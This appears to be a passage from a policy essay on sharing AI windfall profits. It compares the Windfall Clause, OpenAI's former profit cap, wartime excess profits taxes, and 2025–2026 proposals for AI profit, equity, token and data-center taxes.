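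If the firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the winner chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. If Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the safety level is 0.4, so disaster is more likely than not.

Now suppose that all the firms have promised to donate a share τ of the prize, and that each values a donated dollar at 1 − d of a dollar it keeps. Losing is less painful than before, because the losers also value the winner's donations. The winner's safety level becomes

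Δ(1 − τd) / ((1 − τ)e),

again with a maximum of 1. If the firms pledge half the prize and value a donated dollar at 80 cents, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65 even though it gives half the prize away, because it is much more likely to have a prize at all.

In the paper's standard case with two firms, both gain from pledging the entire prize if they value a donated dollar at 60 cents or more. In more dangerous races, they would sign even if they valued donations less. But 60 cents is a lot to expect from ordinary shareholders, who might value money given to strangers at close to nothing.

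The result also requires every competitor to sign, since the pledges only take effect once all have joined. A leader so far ahead that it can be fully safe anyway gains nothing by joining. The model assumes that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster.

Bova and colleagues find that firms would rarely want to leave the agreement as they learned who was ahead, and they take this as evidence that the commitment is credible. But their model assumes that the winner pays, so it doesn't answer Leike's worry about what happens after the race. By then the winner has its profits and has avoided the disaster, so the donation is purely a cost.

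The effect on safety depends on who controls the donations. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects to letting the winning firm's chief executive direct the money. In the model's terms, rivals would then value the donations less, and winning would remain a very large prize. Board oversight might not help much, because shareholders could start electing directors based on how those directors plan to use the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch distribution schemes that give the money to outside bodies, such as a fund run by experts or a trust in which every living person has an equal share.

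### The Clause compared with a tax

O’Keefe and colleagues do not intend the Clause to replace taxation, which they grant has two large advantages. Decisions by democratic institutions are often more legitimate than private giving, and states can compel payment, as the wartime governments did. A private contract also could not stop a government from taxing the windfall.

The report argues that the Clause could start sooner than a tax because it needs the consent of individual firms instead of a political majority. If governments wait until a firm has its windfall, the firm will have vast resources for lobbying against a tax. The Clause can also pay out worldwide, whereas a national tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it, probably a rich one. The report notes that foreign aid made up only 1.2 percent of the American federal budget in 2016.

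A firm that owed both a heavy new tax and its Clause payments might be overburdened. An earlier version of *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggested releasing firms from their obligations if the combined burden passed a reasonable threshold. The 2020 report tentatively proposes that a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax should replace the Clause, but that a badly designed national tax should not. An independent body could decide whether a tax qualified. That would let unelected experts judge a parliament's tax law, at least for the purposes of the contract.

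The report supports taxation, but one reason it gives firms to sign the Clause is that governments may then be less inclined to tax them heavily. To the extent that this is true, the Clause would weaken support for a tax that might have raised more money and been easier to enforce.

In their survey of precedents, O'Keefe and colleagues discuss sovereign wealth funds, which invest government money from oil and other sources, but not the wartime excess profits taxes. They also describe how Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo while the atomic bomb was being developed, made so much money during the war that it feared criticism and nationalization. In 1946 it offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The story supports the claim that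 political risk can make a company generous, but the company chose the amount and the public got nothing.

### What AI firms and their founders have done

No AI company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. The nearest thing to one was OpenAI's cap on profits. In 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, set up a company under the nonprofit's control to raise money from investors. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond the caps. This resembled a wartime tax with an invested-capital base and a 100 percent rate, but the allowance was enormous and covered the whole life of the investment instead of a single year.

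The cap lasted about six years. In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company would replace it with ordinary stock. He argued that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate the field, but not now that there were many strong competitors. OpenAI completed the change that October. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company and the right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

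The Foundation now benefits from any increase in the company's value, whereas under the cap it had to wait until investors had received their maximum return. But if profits became as large as the cap's designers had imagined, the Foundation's share would probably be much smaller than it would have been under the cap.

Elon Musk, another co-founder of OpenAI, sued Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. As Kahn (2026) reports in *Musk’s court fight against OpenAI produces more heat than light*, Musk claimed that they had breached a charitable trust by restructuring OpenAI and moving it away from its nonprofit origins. The case was before a federal court in Oakland in the spring of 2026.

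The cap was part of OpenAI's own structure, so the nonprofit's board and the investors could negotiate a replacement, subject to review by state officials. A Windfall Clause would be a contract with an outside distributor, which could refuse to change it. That is an advantage as long as the distributor is independent and can afford to go to court.

Some founders have promised to give away much of their own wealth. In 2024 Altman signed the Giving Pledge, a public but nonbinding commitment by very wealthy people to give away more than half of their fortunes. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. Such gifts could be very large, and they do not depend on profits reaching 1 percent of gross world product. But they do not include other investors' shares, and the donors choose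 the causes.

Work on who would receive a windfall has progressed further. The Future of Life Institute's page *The Windfall Trust* describes plans for a fund in which everyone on earth would have a share. The institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, was turning the project into a separate organization in late 2024. In a talk for the Foresight Institute, *Windfall Trust*, Anna Yelizarova presented a design that would pay the poorest people first and gradually raise a minimum income for everyone. The Trust now describes its purpose more broadly, as guiding society through the economic transition to AI, and publishes articles and a newsletter by Deric Cheng and others. No company has signed the Windfall Clause, so the Trust has no payments from it to distribute.

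## Taxing AI profits: the proposals of 2025 and 2026 and the wartime design

The US Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax, in force from 1980 to 1988, had little in common with the wartime taxes. It applied to the revenue of domestic oil producers once the price of crude passed a set level. Hebous and colleagues point out that it did not target excess profits. Two producers selling at the same price could owe the same tax even if one had spent far more to extract its oil. Imported oil was exempt, so producers could not pass the tax on to customers, and some evidence suggests that they cut supply.

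The wartime idea came back in 2020, when the pandemic enriched some companies and closed others. Several scholars, including the tax lawyer Reuven Avi-Yonah, called for a new excess profits tax. Canada's parliamentary budget office later estimated that an extra 15 percent tax on big Canadian firms' excess profits in 2020 would have raised $7.9 billion. But the best-known taxes that governments later adopted came with the energy crisis and applied to particular industries. Britain's 2022 levy took 25 percent of oil and gas producers' profits, with large deductions for new investment, and did not compare those profits with a past average. The European Union's levy was closer to the wartime design because it did make that comparison.

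The argument revived in 2026, when war with Iran pushed up oil prices. Simon (2026) reported in *Oil companies are making billions* that some members of Congress wanted to tax the windfall and give the money to lower-income Americans. Fortune's *Trump says oil companies are 'making too much money.'* (2026) cited an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that the industry held $272 billion of windfall cash from the war and had not raised its investment. An oil windfall is comparatively easy to see because everyone knows the price of oil before and after, whereas AI firms have no such price.

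### Who proposes taxing AI profits

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists a windfall profits tax as number 23 of its 34 options but does not recommend any one of them. According to the Tax Foundation's *AI tax policy*, Senator Mark Kelly's plan for an "AI Horizon Fund" suggests taxes on the industry's profits or revenues, among other options, but leaves the mechanism open.

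Faivre and Cen see two uses for a tax of this kind. A tax on economic rent could recover some of the gains from market concentration, since few firms can afford the computing power, energy and staff that the largest models need. An excess profits tax could also raise money from the firms that gain most from large models, because the models' harms may be too diffuse to trace to any one use. If the tax covered all of a firm's profit, the tax office would not have to decide what counts as AI. However, it would tax profits from harmful and beneficial uses equally. Faivre and Cen do not choose between this and other taxes.

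The fullest design, *Taxing Excessive Profits* (Lusiani and Regmi 2025), written for the Roosevelt Institute, proposes a permanent tax on the excess profits of large businesses in every industry, not just AI companies. Its main aim is to reduce market power. One option it discusses is to define excess by the absolute size of the profit, as the Windfall Clause does. Under a schedule by the economist Kimberly Clausing, the corporate tax rate would rise from 21 percent to 35 percent on profits above $10 billion, which would raise more than $90 billion a year if companies did not change their behavior. Avi-Yonah has proposed a top rate of 80 percent.

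The world wars hardly come up in the debate about AI. Lusiani and Regmi discuss the taxes of both wars, but as precedents for taxing large companies in general. Avi-Yonah's *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* does use wartime precedents for AI, but they are agencies that controlled businesses directly: the Food Administration of the First World War and the Office of Price Administration of the Second.

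### One firm under both schemes

A hypothetical AI company earns $200 billion in a year on capital of $1 trillion and made no profit before the boom. In this example, gross world product is $120 trillion and the excess profits tax rate is 50 percent.

| Scheme | Exempt profit | Profit above the exemption | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess profits tax, invested-capital base of 8 percent | $80 billion | $120 billion | $60 billion |
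| Excess profits tax, average-earnings base | $0 | $200 billion | $100 billion |
| Windfall Clause, illustrative function | $120 billion | $80 billion | $0.8 billion |

Under the Clause, the firm would owe 0.4 percent of its profit, or $0.8 billion. The 20 percent bracket would begin only at $1.2 trillion, six times what the firm earns, so a very rich company can owe almost nothing under the Clause. If the same profit came from $2.5 trillion of capital, the return would be exactly 8 percent. The firm would then owe no excess profits tax on the invested-capital base, but it would still owe $0.8 billion under the Clause.

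### Past earnings and the value of a model

The average-earnings base taxes newcomers more heavily than firms that were already highly profitable. An established technology company that averaged $150 billion a year before the boom and now also earns $200 billion would owe $25 billion, a quarter of what the newcomer pays. Lusiani and Regmi reject past-profit baselines partly for this reason. The choice of base also greatly affects revenue. Hebous and colleagues compared the methods on about 3,000 large listed companies in the pandemic year of 2020. Exempting profits equal to 10 percent of shareholders' capital produced more than twice as much excess profit as exempting average profits for 2015 to 2019.

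The invested-capital base treats the two companies alike if they have the same capital, but someone has to measure that capital. A trained model is harder to value than chips and data centers, which have purchase prices, because much of its cost is salaries and computing time, which a firm may deduct as running expenses and never record as capital. If the example firm's books showed only $300 billion of its $1 trillion in capital, its exemption would drop to $24 billion and its tax would rise from $60 billion to $88 billion. If it convinced the tax office that its models and data brought its capital to $2 trillion, its tax would fall to $20 billion.

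Hebous and colleagues think valuation is a bigger problem now than during the world wars, when the taxed firms relied mostly on physical capital. A low valuation is not always unfair, because a firm that has deducted the cost of a model has already received some tax relief for it. But that relief is worth little if the firm had no profits to deduct the cost from at the time.

An AI developer that rents its computers from a cloud company would be much like the wartime firm that leased its plant, because both have large earnings and little capital of their own. Congress could avoid arguments about how to value models as capital by counting only physical property, as it did in 2017 when it taxed certain foreign income of American multinationals above a 10 percent return on such property. But this would treat most of an AI developer's return on research as excess profit.

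### Profits that have not arrived

An excess profits tax raises nothing from a company that makes a loss. According to Ramzanali, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still unprofitable in October 2026 and so paid no federal corporate income tax. The large profits were going to Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell AI infrastructure or distribute AI in their products. A tax adopted in 2026 would have fallen mainly on these five companies.

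Even these companies report much less profit to the tax office than to their shareholders. They received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Ramzanali cites estimates that Amazon paid an effective federal tax rate of 1.4 percent, Microsoft 2.4 percent, Meta 3.6 percent and Alphabet 7.9 percent, compared with the statutory rate of 21 percent.

One reason is that American companies can deduct the full cost of much of their equipment in the year they buy it. If the example firm spent $150 billion on data-center equipment and deducted it all at once, its taxable profit would fall from $200 billion to $50 billion, below its $80 billion exemption, and it would owe no excess profits tax. A permanent tax would mostly just be delayed, because the firm would have no deductions left for the equipment once it began producing income, but a temporary tax might have expired by then.

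Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner have proposed ending these immediate deductions for data centers. Andrew Lautz and two colleagues at the Tax Foundation object that the tax code should treat all business investment alike, and would rather tax the resulting profits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Their argument supports taxing profit instead of equipment, but not necessarily taxing excess profit at a special rate.

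Congress could wait for AI companies' profits to grow before taxing them. In Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Lautz, then at the Bipartisan Policy Center, said that strong profits at AI companies could be a signal for policymakers to get involved. However, Faivre and Cen expect lobbying to weaken any AI tax, and by then the companies would have more money to spend on it. A tax bill does have the advantage that it can pass the Senate by a simple majority under a special budget procedure, whereas most other AI laws would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster.

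### Moving profit abroad

The Dundee jute manufacturers would have had to move their business to India to escape the British duty. A modern multinational can keep its staff in place, assign its patents and software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, and pay that subsidiary to use them. Hebous and colleagues found that multinationals already reported much of their excess profit in small investment hubs. In 2017, excess profits were worth about 1.9 percent of national income in the median hub and 0.01 percent in the median low-income country. If every country taxed only the excess profits reported within its borders, the hubs would gain the most, at least until companies moved the profits again.

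Hebous and colleagues suggest calculating a group's excess profit from its worldwide accounts and dividing it among countries, for instance in proportion to sales. A country with 30 percent of the example firm's sales could then tax 30 percent of the $120 billion excess. At a rate of 50 percent, it would collect $18 billion, wherever the firm had booked the profit.

Hebous and colleagues estimate that multinationals outside oil and mining made excess profits of $2.9 trillion to $6.1 trillion in 2020, depending on how a normal return is defined. A worldwide tax of 10 percent on top of existing taxes would raise around $400 billion a year, or 16 percent of global corporate tax revenue, if companies did not change their behavior.

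A country that used this method alone would probably breach its tax treaties, and a worldwide agreement could take too long to help in an emergency. The United States is better placed than most countries because many of the leading AI companies are American. Lusiani and Regmi propose taxing American corporate groups on their combined worldwide profits and suggest considering an exit tax on companies that move their legal home abroad.

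### Investors who expect the profits

Probably few shipowners bought ships before 1914 in the hope of profiting from a world war. But AI investors are spending money now because they hope for extraordinary profits later, so a tax on those profits could discourage them from investing, even if it exempts a normal return.

For example, an investor might put $100 into a venture that has one chance in ten of being worth $1,200 a year later and will otherwise be worth nothing. On average it will be worth $120. A 50 percent tax on gains above 8 percent takes $546 if the venture succeeds, which reduces the average to about $65, so the investor does not invest.

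The remedy is again for the state to share the losses. If it paid the investor in each failed venture $54, covering half of both the $100 lost and the missing 8 percent return, the average would be $114, still more than the $108 from an ordinary investment. But on ten such ventures, the state would collect $546 from the one success and pay out $486 on the nine failures. Congress seems unlikely to send money to the backers of failed AI companies on that scale. Without refunds, the tax would favor established companies, which can deduct a failed AI project from their other profits.

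Gordon and Patel warn in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that windfalls are also hard to capture in today's tax system and that any real revenue may be years away.

The wartime argument from fairness is also weaker here, because AI firms did not get their profits from a war in which other people were dying, and those profits will not end with a peace treaty. Supporters of AI taxes point instead to public research, the use of other people's writing and art as training data, and workers who may lose their jobs. These arguments apply to planned profits as well as unexpected ones, so they fit the invested-capital base better than a base set by profits in earlier years.

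### Paying in shares

The main rival proposal is the equity tax in Bearer-Friend and Polcz's *Sharing the Algorithm*, which AI companies would pay once by giving the public some of their own shares. Because the tax does not depend on profits, it would reach companies that are still making losses. It would cover their activities worldwide, since a share in the parent company is a share in everything it owns. Moving profits to a subsidiary abroad would therefore not help a company avoid the tax. The public would also get a vote in how the companies are run.

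Senator Bernie Sanders turned the idea into a bill in June 2026. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would transfer half the equity of the largest AI companies to a public fund. Leddy quotes him in *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* describing it as a tax "not on the profits" but on something far more valuable. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from AI, and new companies would owe the tax once their annual AI sales reached $200 million. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund. It would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, partly in direct payments to Americans.

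The LPE Project's *What a tax on AI can teach the left* estimates the half share at $7 trillion. At 5 percent, that would pay out $350 billion a year, although several of the best-known AI companies have yet to make a profit. The estimate depends on investors' expectations, and it would shrink if those proved too high or if the tax lowered share prices.

A half stake in the example firm would entitle the public to half of its profit, or $100 billion a year, compared with $60 billion from the excess profits tax on the invested-capital base. But the equity tax could make a new company's backers lose money. If they put in $100 and the company is worth $120 a year later, when it crosses the sales threshold, the equity tax would leave them with $60. The excess profits tax would take only $6. Most companies with $200 million of AI sales would probably be worth far more than their backers had put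 in, so few investors would lose money. Still, investors would know in advance that they could keep only half of their stake, however well the company did. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that any forecast of the effect on investment is speculative, but they think the rewards from AI are large enough to withstand the tax.

Avi-Yonah doubts that the shares would produce much cash. AI companies do not usually pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise money and might eventually run out. If share prices did not change and no company paid a dividend, a fund that paid out 5 percent a year would have sold more than half its holding after 14 years. If AI did serious harm, voters might also blame the government as a part owner.

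Avi-Yonah values public ownership mainly for the control it gives the government. He would give the government a "golden share", a special share with power over important decisions, and he thinks the government may eventually have to regulate AI companies as public utilities. The excess profits tax he supported in 2020, by contrast, would have taken companies' money but left their owners in charge.

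The courts might block an equity tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect companies to argue that it is a seizure of property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. The LPE Project article cites a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, but the comparison is imperfect because shares can carry votes in a company. An excess profits tax avoids the question because companies pay it in cash.

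Norway, Alaska and other places already have public funds that own shares, and the idea has support outside the left. Faivre and Cen note that OpenAI revived Sam Altman's proposal for an American Equity Fund, which would distribute gains from owning AI capital. In June 2026 President Trump said he would meet AI companies to discuss possible federal stakes in them.

### Taxing use, or taxing capital in general

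Other bills would tax AI activity, which is easier to observe than excess profit. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would tax tokens, the small units of text that language models process, and spend the money on housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly. Wyden has proposed a new excise tax on data centers and smaller tax breaks for them, and Virginia lawmakers have approved a tax on the electricity that data centers use.

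Gordon and Patel of the Tax Policy Center think all of these taxes would disappoint, because none could both raise a lot of money and sharply reduce the use of AI. They don't apply this criticism to a windfall profits tax, but they doubt it would raise enough money soon enough to matter for the national debt. Official projections show federal debt rising from 101 percent of national income to 175 percent by 2056. In the most optimistic AI scenario they cite, it still reaches about 126 percent.

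AI might also reduce the taxes governments collect from wages. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reports a worst case from the Windfall Trust in which job losses cut tax revenue in developed countries by 15 percent. In the same article, Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation says much of the conversation about AI is "fear-based at the moment".

Gordon and Patel would prefer heavier taxes on all income from capital. Their options include raising tax rates on corporate profits and capital gains, and ending the rule that wipes out the tax on an investment's past gains when its owner dies. Such taxes would reach the rise in AI share prices without anyone having to define a normal profit, but capital gains would still not be taxed until the owners sold or died.
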